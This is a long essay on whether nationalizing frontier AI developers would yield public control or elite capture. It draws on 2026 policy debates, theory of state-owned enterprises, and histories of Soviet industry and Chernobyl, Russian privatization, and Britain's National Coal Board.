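# Would Nationalizing Frontier AI Developers Deliver Public Control or Elite Capture?

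## What nationalizing an AI developer would mean, and how to judge the result

Nationalization transfers all or a controlling part of a private company's ownership to the state. Governments have nationalized coal mines, banks, railways and oil fields. In 2026, American politicians on the left and right discussed similar measures for frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Supporters expect public control, meaning that citizens could act through elected and legally bound bodies to learn what such a company does, change what it does, and remove the people who run it. Opponents expect elite capture, in which a small group of managers, ruling politicians, senior officials or contractors uses a public enterprise for its own benefit.

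Nationalizing AI developers became a practical question in the summer of 2026. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a one-time tax, payable in stock, that would give a public fund half of the largest AI companies. OpenAI discussed giving the government a 5 percent stake, according to Reuters' *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake* (2026). President Trump remarked that he and Sanders were not far apart on the economics. *The Trump-Sanders plan to nationalize AI*, a free-market critique from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, takes the remark as a sign that the argument has moved from how to regulate AI to who owns it. Some executives had already considered government ownership. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, mused in public that "it might be better if building AGI were a government project", as Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government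 Will Nationalize AI* records (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that matches people at all kinds of tasks). Governments have been nationalizing other industries too. A Reuters columnist cites Cornell professor Nicholas Mulder, who identifies a fourth wave of nationalizations in a century, with governments taking half a trillion dollars of assets since 2020.

### The range of state control

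Most ways a state can influence a company fall well short of ownership. The mildest is regulation, which lets the state require tests, forbid a release and fine a company that disobeys, under rules that bind every developer. A regulator cannot tell a company what to build instead, and the state collects only ordinary tax. The federal testing scheme of June 2026 is weaker than regulation. Trump's executive order asks developers to submit advanced models for a 30-day government review before release, but Fortune (2026) stresses that submission is voluntary.

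A government that buys AI can set terms in the contract, such as what the model must do and where it runs. Its leverage depends on how badly the seller needs the money. The Pentagon's 2025 contracts with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI were worth up to $200 million each, a small sum for companies spending tens of billions, as the journalist Spencer Ackerman noted that November in Forever Wars' *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy*. The president can also use an emergency law, the Defense Production Act of 1950, to make the government a priority customer for whatever national security requires.

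A golden share gives its holder a veto over named decisions, whatever fraction of the company it represents. The state can use one to stop a sale to foreigners or the closure of a plant, but not to start anything. The veto covers only the decisions listed, so a state with a veto over takeovers alone could not use it to block a model release.

With a minority stake, the state collects dividends and votes in proportion to its holding, and it may also get a seat on the board. Where company law requires a two-thirds vote for a merger or a new charter, a shareholder with just over a third can block either. If the state's shares carry no votes, it gets money but no say. With a majority stake, the state elects the board, which chooses the chief executive. The company is then a state-owned enterprise, meaning one that sells goods or services under a controlling state shareholder. Norway owns 34 percent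 of the bank DNB, 53.97 percent of the telephone company Telenor and 67 percent of the energy company Equinor, according to People's Policy Project (2026), a left-wing think tank.

The next two forms of ownership have no private shareholders. A public corporation is a wholly state-owned body created by statute. The minister typically appoints its board and can give it general directions, but its managers make the daily decisions. A government department doesn't have that independence. The minister gives orders, civil servants carry them out, and the legislature approves the budget.

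This ranks the forms by formal power, which can differ from practical power. A regulator that can withhold permission has more say over an unsafe release than a finance ministry with 34 percent of the votes.

Governments can also move along the range by degrees without buying anything. Writers on AI policy call this soft nationalization: officials gain a say over a company's decisions through reporting duties, contracts, security rules and emergency powers, while private investors keep the shares. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, an essay of 2026, sets out a likely American sequence. Officials start by demanding visibility, in the form of evaluations, incident reports and disclosure of large computing clusters. Conditional permission follows, with the government having a say in who may use the riskiest models. After that comes operational integration,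 in which a laboratory runs classified projects and leans on defense contracts. Seizure waits for a crisis, or for the failure of everything milder. (Adam Thierer, in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), uses "soft" for equity stakes and profit-sharing partnerships. That is nearly the reverse arrangement, since a passive shareholder has a claim on the money and may have no say at all.)

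Part of this sequence has already happened. In mid-2026 the US government directed a temporary restriction on access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model because it believed it knew of a way to bypass the model's safeguards. Anthropic maintained that the problem was limited. The government owned no part of Anthropic, and it was unclear who had the authority to decide, as the Cairo Review points out. The 2025 paper *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* judged full nationalization "very unlikely", citing cost, legal challenges and lack of state capacity. It expected a partnership that would let the companies keep making profits. The paper predates the Sanders bill, but those obstacles remain.

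### From the voter to the engineer

Suppose a country has nationalized its leading AI developer, and most voters want it to hold back any model that could help someone make a pathogen. The legislature they elect passes a law requiring this. A minister answers to the legislature and appoints the developer's board. The board hires a chief executive, who directs the managers, who direct the engineers who run the tests. An engineer then finds a worrying result that nobody above her knows about. Her manager has a launch date to meet. The chief executive would rather bring the board a solution than a delay, the board meets only a few times a year, and the minister has other enterprises to oversee. The voters can respond at the next election, when they will also be voting on every other issue.

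Economists call the difficulty at each of these links a principal-agent problem, in which an owner (the principal) struggles to make a better-informed manager (the agent) act in the owner's interest. Private companies have this problem too, but shareholders who distrust the management can sell their shares, while citizens have no shares in a ministry to sell. If enough shareholders sell, a falling share price or a takeover bid puts pressure on the executives.

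State ownership also tends to complicate control over a firm's managers. *State-Owned Enterprises as Institutional Actors in Contemporary Capitalism and Beyond* (Butzbach, Fuller and colleagues, 2025) brings together research on how the managers of state firms gain autonomy. When several public bodies share supervision, each is tempted to leave the work to the others, and a manager can play one off against another. The state also tends to pursue commercial, social and political goals at once, so a manager who misses one target can usually point to another. Managers had such leeway even in state-socialist Europe before 1989. In France, the electricity company EDF lobbied in Brussels against the French government's own position on clean energy regulation. Tighter control could reduce innovation, however, since the paper also cites work that associates managers' autonomy with more innovation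 under certain circumstances.

Nationalization can also create a soft budget constraint, the expectation that the state will cover an enterprise's losses, which weakens the enterprise's reason to avoid them. The Hungarian economist János Kornai coined the term for firms in socialist economies, but the problem can arise in other economies too. Suppose a state laboratory spends $10 billion on a training run and the model disappoints, but another $5 billion would salvage something worth $6 billion. Paying would reduce the ministry's loss from $10 billion to $9 billion, so it pays. Each decision is sensible when the minister makes it, yet the public has spent $15 billion on a $6 billion model, and a chief executive who foresaw the rescue had little reason to be careful at the start. Politics makes refusal even harder, because closing the laboratory would eliminate jobs and embarrass whoever nationalized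 it. Fines also become a weaker deterrent, because a fine on a wholly state-owned company moves money from one public account to another.

Private companies can acquire the same expectation if they become important enough. Forever Wars quotes OpenAI's finance chief speaking in 2025 of a government "backstop" for financing chips and other infrastructure. The problem therefore already exists in AI to some degree, though nationalization would make the promise of rescue much more believable.

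### Who does the capturing

Managers capture an enterprise when they use knowledge its owner lacks to run it for their own pay, comfort or ambition. They can do this on a large scale. David Maxwell of Fannie Mae, the American mortgage company, for example, pushed the state to create new institutions for financing home loans, which Butzbach and colleagues call "ultimately very risky" and link to the 2007–2008 financial crisis.

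Rulers have other aims, such as giving jobs to supporters, raising campaign money, and keeping a factory open in a district they need to win. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, has reported that state enterprises can be used as "conduits for political finance, patronage, and personal or related-party enrichment" (quoted in Thierer). An AI developer would also offer rulers control over a system that answers the public's questions.

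For senior officials, the reward is more often a later job running the enterprise they supervised, and they are reluctant to expose colleagues who took the same route. Even honest officials can gradually come to side with the companies they oversee. The economist Alfred Kahn, writing in 1971 about utility commissions, observed that a regulator responsible for an industry's performance comes to "identify the interest of the public with that of the existing companies".

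Finally, contractors and investors profit from the terms of the deal. Contractors may sell to the enterprise at inflated prices, and investors may hold shares in a failing company when the government buys it.

Fixing one of these problems can make another worse. Keeping an enterprise at a distance from ministers protects it from patronage but leaves its managers with less supervision. If a minister can sack the chief executive at will, the managers are easier to control, but the minister gains a great deal of patronage. An enterprise can also look captured when it is doing what the public wants, as when state mines lose money supplying the cheap coal that voters asked for.

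### The case for, the case against

In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026) calls AI a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of oligarchs, and takes much of his evidence from the industry. Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10 percent. Anthropic is promoting a draft bill under which, by Ackerman's account, regulators would block a model that risked killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion of damage. Ackerman reads these thresholds as permission for any harm below them, which is a harsh reading of the trigger for one regulatory power. His larger complaint, which does not depend on that reading, is that outsiders cannot see into the laboratories and so cannot tell whether the people there are "building an extinction machine or simply engaged in now-routine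 fraud".

Many readers thought Ackerman was proposing a bailout. In a new preface, Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, answered that the owners should get nothing, because the issue is sovereignty, and that the government should use the Defense Production Act. His essay from the year before is more candid about how weak the Act may be for this purpose. The Supreme Court ruled in 1952 that President Truman could not seize the steel industry, and in 1953 Congress let the Act's power to requisition property lapse. In that earlier essay, Ackerman conceded that outright nationalization might be out of reach. He looked instead to a time when the companies ask for rescue and the government could dictate nearly confiscatory terms. Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, would also wait until investors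 walk away, and would then turn the companies into public laboratories. The Constitution is a further obstacle. Somin (2026), in *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms*, argues that taking even half the stock would violate the Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause, which requires just compensation for private property. Taking all of the stock without compensation would be even harder to defend.

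Two economists, Taimur Baig of the Singaporean bank DBS and Anthony Annett, formerly of the International Monetary Fund, made a calmer version of the case in Singapore's Business Times in May 2026. *Who should own AI?* (Khanna, 2026) summarizes their arguments before disputing them. First, they argue that AI could disable power grids or help design a lethal pathogen, and that states keep nuclear technology, which is similarly useful and dangerous, under their own control. Second, a few firms are building systems that whole economies may come to run on, and economic power on that scale turns into political power. Third, the public paid for decades of the underlying research and produced the training data, so it deserves a share of the returns. Baig and Annett would accept partial public ownership. In *Kopi Time E178*, a DBS podcast episode on which they discuss the article, the question is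 whether the public sector should hold at least "a substantial part" of the equity.

Khanna replies that a government can fence and inspect uranium, whereas AI is code and know-how that has already spread across borders. He grants that the nuclear comparison has some force for the few most capable models, but would not extend it to chips, data centers or small application companies. Even for those models, he expects state ownership to produce AI that is safer but slower to arrive and less capable. Anyone who takes Hubinger's estimate seriously may not see that as an objection.

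Thierer argues that competition reveals which ideas work by letting many firms try, and notes that some of today's leading AI companies were unknown a few years ago. If the government owns part of one firm, he argues, officials will favor it over the next newcomer, companies will put their effort into pleasing politicians, and politicians will try to influence the models' output. As a warning, he cites the Civil Aeronautics Board, the agency that set American airline fares and routes. Kahn, whom President Carter chose to help fix the agency, concluded that the airlines had captured it so thoroughly that only abolishing it would help consumers. Those airlines were private, so the example is not direct evidence against state ownership. It does show how officials behave when they become responsible for the health of particular companies, which can happen whether or not the government owns shares.

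David Sacks, until recently Trump's chief adviser on AI, fears a "corporate-government fusion" and a "central government AI" that would curate what people see, rewrite history and make benefits depend on approved behavior (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*). A private company with the same ambitions would face competitors and would have no police force.

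Supporters of nationalization answer that the fusion is happening anyway. The laboratories already sell to the Pentagon, and Ackerman argued in Forever Wars that only the state has the power to match theirs. Jacobin's *Everybody Should Welcome Nationalizing AI* (2026) adds that executives who predict mass unemployment from their own products can hardly call partial nationalization unfair. Thierer replies that broad taxes can share the wealth and general rules can deal with the risks, without the government owning shares. Some on the left also oppose nationalization. Jacobin's *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI* (2026) argues that AI is a tool for cheapening labor and that a new owner would not change what employers use it for.

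Both camps warn of unaccountable power, but each overlooks the danger of giving it to the holder it prefers. The plan Ackerman sketched in 2025 relies on presidential orders and gives the military "operational control" of data centers, which is close to what Sacks dreads. Ackerman also admitted that he had no full program for what would come next. Thierer and Sacks rely on competition to restrain a handful of very large firms, but competition does little about a risk that every one of those firms has a commercial reason to take. The camps disagree about how far voters can restrain a state that owns the company, and there is a century of evidence on that question.

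### Four questions for any state enterprise

Arguments about nationalization often conflate ownership, control and safety regulation, which can exist separately. Ownership means holding the shares and collecting the gains. Control is the power to decide what the company does. Safety regulation is the power to stop dangerous work, whoever owns or runs the company. The Fable 5 restriction was control without ownership, while a non-voting stake gives its holder a share of the gains but no power over the company's decisions.

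Senator Sanders wants one instrument to do all three jobs. Ma reports him saying that his bill would let the government block decisions that could harm Americans as well as share the profits. *Would Public Ownership Push Us Towards AI Sovereignty?* (2026) quotes Todd Tucker, who likewise values "greater democratic control" above the money. But a government that owns half the stock gains whenever the company ships a profitable model, and so loses by stopping one. In *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, Kalash (2026) argues that a government cannot credibly be "shareholder, customer, regulator and competition authority" at once without firewalls between the roles. This is the case for separation of functions, which means giving policy, commercial operation and safety regulation to different bodies so that none judges its own work. Kalash would put any stake in a separate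 fund with capped or suspended votes, which would remove much of the conflict but also the democratic control that Tucker wants.

Soviet ministries, British coal, a French bank, Norwegian oil, Chinese state firms, American bomb laboratories and Washington's recent shareholdings all combined these powers differently. Four questions make them comparable:

1. Who could overrule the managers? A statute may give a minister the power, but the minister also needs to know what is going on and to have some reason to act.
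2. Who could stop unsafe work? The answer should name a person or body, and it matters whether that body also had production targets to meet.
3. Who received the gains? Dividends are the visible part. Salaries, secure jobs, cheap supplies, contracts and political credit count as well.
4. What happened after a failure? Here the test is whether the public learned the truth and how soon, who lost their posts, who paid the victims or the creditors, and whether anyone changed the rules before the next one.

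## Soviet industrial ministries and the Chernobyl reactor

From the early 1930s until its last years, the Soviet state owned almost every factory, mine and power station. It ran them through ministries, each in charge of one industry, such as coal, aviation or electric power. A factory director answered to the ministry, the minister to the government, and the government to the Politburo, the small committee that led the Communist Party. No private shareholder or opposition party could block its decisions. If ownership alone gave control, Soviet leaders should have had more control than almost any other owner in history.

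Historians could check this properly only after 1991, when many of the archives opened. *Allocation under Dictatorship* (Gregory and Harrison 2005) surveys the research that followed, mostly on the years before Stalin's death in 1953. Stalin could overrule anyone on any matter he took up. In the 1930s he and the Politburo made 2,300 to 3,500 recorded decisions a year, some of them about vegetable prices in Moscow. But he depended on his managers to tell him what their factories could do, and they had good reasons to withhold that information.

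### Plans, bonuses and hidden reserves

The state planning agency, Gosplan, proposed output targets for each ministry, and the ministry divided its target among its factories. Directors who met their targets earned bonuses, but those who missed them could lose their bonus or their post and, under Stalin, could face worse punishment. Everyone therefore bargained over targets. Ministries proposed modest targets to Gosplan and quietly set tougher ones for their factories, which gave them a margin if some fell short. They also sent their figures late or left them out, sometimes citing national security. In April 1933, Gosplan complained that the ministries' plans were too incomplete to use.

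Directors did the same to the ministries, understating what they could produce and overstating the supplies they needed. Gregory and Harrison quote a minister of heavy industry who asked how his factories could fulfill their programs in full with half the supplies they had requested. An official replied that he had wondered too and had suspected leftover stocks, so he checked the previous year and found that output had reached 103 percent of plan with 40 percent of the requested supplies.

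When Soviet planners could not trust a factory's report of its capacity, they set next year's target slightly above this year's output. Russians called this planning "from the achieved level". Economists call the result the ratchet effect, because the target only goes up.

Suppose two directors run identical factories, each able to make 115 units this year against a plan of 100. Each director earns a bonus of 30 percent of salary for meeting the plan, plus 2 percent for every unit above it. The first makes 110 units and earns a 50 percent bonus, and the ministry sets his plan at 110 for next year. The second cautiously stops at 102, earns 34 percent, and gets a plan of 102. The next year, a supplier problem limits both factories to 106 units. The first director makes all 106, misses his plan and gets no bonus. The second makes 104 and earns another 34 percent. Over the two years, the second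 director has earned bonuses worth 68 percent of a year's salary and the first only 50 percent, although the first produced 216 units and the second 206. The ministry also now believes that the second director's factory can make about 104 units a year.

The American economist Joseph Berliner interviewed former Soviet managers who had left the country. In *Factory and Manager in the USSR* (1957), he described the reserve they kept for bad years as a "safety factor". Financial losses worried them less because the state covered them, an arrangement known as the soft budget constraint. Kornai attributed this arrangement to politics, and Gregory and Harrison found that the documents largely support him. They show that in the 1920s the leadership chose to cover industry's losses to pursue industrial and military goals regardless of cost. Quality also suffered because a plan in rubles did not measure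 it. In 1934, the managers of one aircraft factory were reprimanded for poor work and, days later, rewarded for fulfilling the plan.

Putting trusted people in charge did not help for long. Sergo Ordzhonikidze pursued disloyal managers when he headed the party's control commission, then defended them ardently once he became minister of heavy industry. Stalin did not trust ministers to report on results they had to deliver, so he kept Gosplan small and made it responsible only for telling him the truth. This separation was crude and gave Gosplan's officials little protection. Nikolai Voznesensky, its chief in the 1940s, was unpopular with the other leaders, who eventually turned Stalin against him, and Stalin had him shot. Separating the reporting of results from their delivery was still a sound principle, but the managers of Soviet nuclear power did not follow it.

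### Two ministries and one reactor

In 1966 a Soviet government decree divided responsibility for a new type of nuclear power station. The Ministry of Medium Machine Building, which ran the nuclear weapons program, took charge of the reactor, the RBMK, and its fuel. The Ministry of Power was to run the stations. Much of what outsiders know about the result comes from *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), a reassessment by advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency that includes the findings of a Soviet commission under the engineer Nikolai Shteynberg. For the station at Chernobyl, in Ukraine, planners compared three reactors and rated the RBMK worst on engineering and economics. The two ministries first approved a gas-cooled design, then switched to the RBMK in 1969 because they could get the equipment more easily.

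An RBMK uses graphite to sustain the chain reaction and water to carry away the heat. The water also absorbs some of the neutrons that drive the reaction. When it boils into steam it absorbs fewer, so the reaction speeds up and makes more steam. Engineers call this a positive void coefficient. The designers accepted a large one to get more energy out of each load of fuel. Soviet rules allowed this kind of feedback only if the designers proved that the reactor would be safe under all operating conditions, and Shteynberg's commission found no such proof.

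The control rods, which operators lower into the core to stop the reaction, made this worse. Most rods had a length of graphite hanging below the part that absorbs neutrons. When a rod was fully raised, the graphite sat in the middle of the core with 1.25 meters of water below it. Lowering the rod replaced that water with graphite, which absorbs fewer neutrons. An emergency shutdown could therefore speed up the reaction at the bottom of the core for the first few seconds.

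The rules also required designers to list every departure from the safety standards and get the nuclear inspectorate's permission for each one. The designers of Chernobyl's Unit 4 listed none. The inspectorate approved their safety report in May 1975. At the time, the inspectorate was a division of the Ministry of Medium Machine Building, whose reactor it was judging.

### What the designers knew and the operators did not

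In November 1975 an accident at the first RBMK, near Leningrad, released radioactivity. The official explanation was a manufacturing defect in one fuel channel. A commission appointed by the Ministry of Medium Machine Building evidently suspected something worse, because in 1976 it called for urgent work on whether the shutdown system could cope with the steam effect. The Kurchatov Institute, the reactor's scientific manager, wanted an additional, faster system, but none was installed until after Chernobyl. Nor did anyone tell the people in charge of running RBMK stations what had really happened. "We did not know that in 1975 something similar had happened," Chernobyl's director, Viktor Bryukhanov, told the Politburo in July 1986. The quotation comes from the meeting's working notes, which the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, has published as *CC CPSU Politburo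 Session July 3 1986*.

In late 1983, engineers measured the rod effect directly while starting up two new reactors, one at Ignalina in Lithuania and Unit 4 at Chernobyl. In December, the Kurchatov Institute warned that a fuller analysis would probably reveal more dangerous situations. It proposed redesigning the rods and, in the meantime, limiting how many rods operators could fully raise. In February 1984, the chief designer's institute told all RBMK stations that it intended to set this limit at 150 of the 211 rods. Shteynberg's commission considered even that too loose. The limit never came into force, and according to the IAEA report, "apparently the matter was forgotten".

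The stations had therefore heard of a coming restriction, but their staff had no explanation of the danger behind it. The operating rules already required the equivalent of at least 15 rods in the core. Operators thought this rule was meant to keep the power evenly spread, and did not know that the emergency shutdown depended on it. Bryukhanov told the Politburo that he had not known the reason for the rule.

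The Ministry of Power had little incentive to question the reactor's safety. Its station director received double salary for meeting the electricity quota, and the other staff's pay also depended on output. Chernobyl had 104 emergency shutdowns during the five-year plan that ended in 1985, yet the ministry's governing board had not discussed nuclear safety since 1983. In another set of notes on the July meeting, also from the National Security Archive, deputy minister Gennady Shasharin admits that he had known the reactor was unreliable, "but you will not find it in the papers".

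The KGB also watched the station, and the National Security Archive's *Top Secret Chernobyl* collection includes reports from the KGB's Ukrainian branch. In February 1979 the KGB's chairman, Yuri Andropov, warned the party's Central Committee that builders at Chernobyl were departing from the design in ways that could cause accidents. His memorandum was about bad construction, and the KGB was unlikely to notice a flaw in the physics of the control rods.

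The inspectorate was part of the Ministry of Medium Machine Building until only two or three years before the accident. After it became a separate committee, the country still had no nuclear law for it to enforce, and it lacked the staff and money to analyze designs itself. Its inspectors examined only the nuclear parts of a station. Another agency checked the pressurized pipes, and the Ministry of Power's own inspectors checked the generators. The IAEA advisers concluded that the regulators could not withstand the pressure for production.

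### The explosion and the blame

On the night of April 25–26, 1986, engineers at Unit 4 tested whether a turbine spinning down after a power failure could run essential equipment until the diesel generators started. The station had not submitted the test program to the inspectorate, because its director, Bryukhanov, regarded the test as part of a routine shutdown. The program called for at least 700 megawatts of heat. The operators let the power collapse, could raise it only to 200, and went ahead. By then they had raised so many control rods that the equivalent of only six to eight remained in the core.

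At about 1:23:40 a.m., an operator pressed the emergency shutdown button. Later calculations showed that, with the equivalent of seven control rods in the core, the shutdown system would add to the reaction for the first eight seconds. The government commission estimated that the reactor exploded after about six seconds. The IAEA advisers doubt that anyone will ever know for certain whether the rods were the final cause, but they think it is enough that the rods could have been. They still judge the operators harshly for changing the test on the spot.

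At the Politburo meeting on July 3, the two ministries blamed each other. Asked who was responsible for the 104 shutdowns, Alexander Meshkov, first deputy minister of medium machine building, replied, "This is not our station, it belongs to the Ministry of Energy," according to the National Security Archive notes. His minister, Efim Slavsky, called the disaster a "hand-made explosion". Shteynberg's commission later found that both attitudes resulted from how the state had organized the industry. Each body answered only for its own part of the work, and reorganizations had abolished some of the bodies that made the important decisions, leaving "dangerous facilities for which no one is responsible".

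Boris Shcherbina, who led the government's investigation, gave the Politburo a fairly honest account. He put the operators' mistakes first but also described the flaws in the reactor and its rods. Seven weeks later, Soviet scientists presented the accident to foreign experts in Vienna without disclosing the problem with the rods, and blamed the operators almost entirely. The IAEA's advisers found this plausible. So did Western nuclear spokesmen, who were trying to reassure their own public, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The advisers did not correct the record until 1992, when they accepted that some of the operators' supposed violations had broken no rule.

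The punishments matched the Vienna version. In July 1986 the Politburo dismissed some senior people, including Shasharin and Meshkov, as well as the head of the inspectorate and a deputy director of the design institute. But the six people convicted in court in 1987 had all worked at the station. Bryukhanov, the chief engineer and his deputy each got ten years. The other three got between two and five years, including the inspectorate's representative at the site, who had held very little power to stop anything. No designer stood trial. Slavsky, a minister since 1957, stayed in office until he retired in November 1986. The public, which nominally owned the reactor, paid for the evacuation and the cleanup.

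State ownership made the repairs quick. Less than six weeks after the explosion, the authorities announced the main changes for every RBMK in the country, including a higher minimum number of rods in the core. Shteynberg's commission concluded from this speed that the designers must already have known what was wrong and how to fix it.

### From control to ownership

For most of the Soviet period, managers benefited from their positions through bonuses, perks and an easier life. Gregory and Harrison found that most illegal dealing under Stalin was meant to fulfill the plan, though the easier plans of later years may have left more room for private theft. A director might control a huge factory for decades but could not sell it or leave it to his children.

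Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms loosened this arrangement before anything had replaced it. A 1987 law gave state enterprises more control over their output and finances, and a 1988 law allowed private cooperatives. A director could now help set up a cooperative, sell it the factory's goods at the low state price, and share the profit when it resold them at whatever buyers would pay. In 1989 the entire Ministry of the Gas Industry became a state company, Gazprom, headed by the minister, Viktor Chernomyrdin.

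In *Stealing the State* (1998), the political scientist Steven Solnick compared what followed to a bank run. Officials had left the assets in their care alone as long as their superiors seemed able to punish theft. Once a few stole and went unpunished, the rest had reason to hurry before others took what was left. Solnick studied the Communist youth league, among other bodies, where officials moved the organization's money and privileges into private businesses. One of them, Mikhail Khodorkovsky, went on to build the bank Menatep.

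After the Soviet Union collapsed, Russia's mass privatization of 1992–1994 let managers and workers buy control of most medium and large firms cheaply. The most notorious sales came in late 1995, when the government, short of cash before an election, borrowed from banks against its shares in some of the country's most valuable companies. Banks bid for the right to make the loans, and a lender could sell the shares if the government defaulted, which it did. In several cases the bank that organized an auction also won it, directly or through a front company. Uneximbank, led by the former foreign trade official Vladimir Potanin, obtained control of Norilsk Nickel, a giant metals producer, for a loan of about $170 million. That was barely above the starting price, and the organizers had disqualified a bid of about twice as much. Menatep won 45 percent of the oil company Yukos for $159 million.

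### Dictatorship or state ownership?

Supporters of nationalization can fairly object that a dictatorship did all this, and that a democracy would act differently as an owner. Much of the Chernobyl story supports them. No newspaper could report what had really happened at Leningrad in 1975, no opposition politician could ask about it, and no operator could sue the designers. Gregory and Harrison connect the chaos of planning to Stalin's refusal to be bound by any rule.

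Valery Legasov, the scientist who presented the Soviet account in Vienna, told the Politburo that a conference that spring had judged Finland's Loviisa station, which used Soviet equipment, the best-performing in the world. Loviisa belonged to a state-owned utility in a democracy, and the Finns had replaced all the automatic controls with Western ones. Its reactors were of a different and safer Soviet type than Chernobyl's, and the conference can hardly have measured safety alone, since it ranked the Leningrad station third. But Loviisa does show that a state owner can insist on changes to a supplier's design.

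Gregory (2004), in *The political economy of Stalinism*, argues that the Soviet economy failed mainly because of its system, rather than because of Stalin and his successors. This does not establish whether state ownership caused the failure, because the system also included central planning and one-party rule. The ratchet effect, in which good results lead to higher targets and so discourage effort, can occur without any of the three. A private company that bases its sales staff's targets on last year's sales also teaches them to hold back, though it can compare its results with a competitor's.

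Several causes of the accident could have arisen in a democracy. A minister anywhere can tie a plant director's pay to output or leave inspectors inside the organization they inspect. In the United States, one agency both promoted and regulated nuclear power until the mid-1970s. Dictatorship had more influence on how long the mistakes went uncorrected. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a privately owned American plant, the industry and its regulator made far-reaching changes. The IAEA report faults the Soviet Union for not acting on the same lessons.

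The auctions of 1995 are harder to blame on dictatorship. Russia had an elected president, a hostile parliament and newspapers that reported the rigging as it happened, and the shares changed hands anyway. Its democratic institutions were only a few years old, and an older democracy might have stopped the sales. But the buyers did not need secrecy, because the government wanted their money and support more than a fair price.

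## Britain's National Coal Board and the Aberfan disaster

Britain kept elections, opposition parties and a free press when it nationalized coal, so its experience is a fairer test of what a democratic state can do as an owner. Clement Attlee's Labour government, elected in 1945, bought out about 800 companies, and the new National Coal Board took charge of their 958 collieries on January 1, 1947. By 1950 the industry employed 735,800 people, according to Eliasberg in *The Nationalized Industries and Services*.

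### Morrison's public corporation

Herbert Morrison, the minister who led the nationalization program, had designed it in a 1933 book. Parliament would transfer a whole industry to a public corporation, whose board would run it at arm's length from the minister who appointed it. Morrison wanted these boards to be free from political interference, the Treasury and the profit motive, according to *Power Failure* by the legal scholar Andrew Woodhouse (2026). Morrison was especially worried that politicians would lobby managers for favors before elections. The Coal Board only had to break even on average over good and bad years.

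Tutton (2019) explains in *Political control of state-owned utilities in the UK* that ministers kept the power to veto a board's large investment programs. They could also give the board a formal direction when the national interest required it, and had to answer to Parliament for doing so.

The minister did not run the mines, so members of Parliament could not normally question him about how the Board ran them. S. O. Davies, a former miner and the Labour member for the Welsh town of Merthyr Tydfil, supported nationalization but objected that this part of the bill put the industry in the hands of "unelected and unrepresentative men". He complained that if hundreds died in a local pit, he would have no right to ask about it. According to Hansard (1967), the official record of Parliament's debates, he reminded the Commons of this in October 1967, after the Aberfan disaster had killed 144 people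 in his constituency.

An independent tribunal valued the collieries at £164.66 million. The government paid the owners largely in its own bonds and charged the cost to the Board as a debt, so the owners exchanged a troubled industry for a safe income. Some of their executives stayed on. Lord Hyndley, the Board's first chairman, had been managing director of Powell Duffryn, one of the largest coal companies, until 1946. At least two of the Board's eight other members, the mining engineers Charles Reid and T. E. B. Young, also came from coal companies, while Walter Citrine and Ebby Edwards came from the trade unions. Miners who had hoped to run the pits themselves often found the old manager still in charge.

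### Pressure without orders

Ministers rarely used their power to give formal directions, which were public and which they had to defend in Parliament. Tutton found that they preferred informal influence, such as a private conversation with the chairman, because it avoided this scrutiny and let them intervene often. The Coal Board, for example, had an understanding with the government that it would consult the minister before raising prices. When the pound came under pressure in 1957, the Chancellor asked all the nationalized industries to freeze their prices, as Woodhouse recounts.

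Private pressure from ministers made the Board's results hard to judge. Suppose the Board needs to charge £5 a ton to cover its costs, and the minister privately persuades the chairman to charge £4.80. If the Board sells 200 million tons, it loses £40 million. The minister can tell Parliament that the Board sets prices, while the chairman can hint to journalists that politicians caused the loss. If bad management has cost another £20 million, an outsider sees a £60 million loss and has no way to tell how much of it came from the low price and how much from bad management.

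Ministers described pit closures in much the same way. In February 1969 an MP asked how a "recent policy decision" on the rate of closures would affect Scotland. The answer, in Hansard (1969), gave the Board's forecast that Scottish pits would lose somewhat fewer jobs than the 5,800 lost in 1968, then added that "colliery closures are a matter for the Board". The MPs asking the questions plainly believed the government had a say.

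A determined board could also resist its minister. In the late 1940s, the minister Hugh Gaitskell wanted electricity to cost more at peak times because a shortage of power stations was causing repeated power cuts. The electricity board wanted to keep bills low for working-class families, and Gaitskell backed down. Lord Robens, who chaired the Coal Board from 1961 to 1971, went further and declared, according to an MP in Hansard (1968), that he was responsible to the nation as a whole and not to individual ministers, who came and went. Of the two, however, only the minister could dismiss him.

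The Commons Select Committee on Nationalised Industries reviewed the system in 1968, after interviewing ministers, civil servants and board chairmen. It concluded that ministers had more or less reversed Morrison's plan by giving boards little general guidance while interfering in details. The committee proposed a new ministry to oversee the efficiency of all the boards, with energy and transport policy left to other departments, but the government rejected the proposal.

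In 1976 the National Economic Development Office, a public body that advised on economic policy, studied the industries again. It found "confusion and lack of trust" between managers, politicians and civil servants in the state's truck and bus companies, the trade magazine Commercial Motor reported. It proposed a Policy Council for each industry to settle the objectives within which the board would manage. A minister could still overrule the council in extreme circumstances, but only through a specific, published direction, according to Commercial Motor's *State transport needs re-think*. Ministers had avoided public directions for thirty years, and they rejected this proposal too.

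### Fewer deaths underground

The Board did better on safety than in its relations with ministers. By the official count, accidents killed about 860 coal miners in 1938, or roughly 1.1 for every thousand employed. In 1946, the last year of private ownership, the rate was about 0.8. It rose slightly in 1947, then fell to about 0.4 by the mid-1960s.

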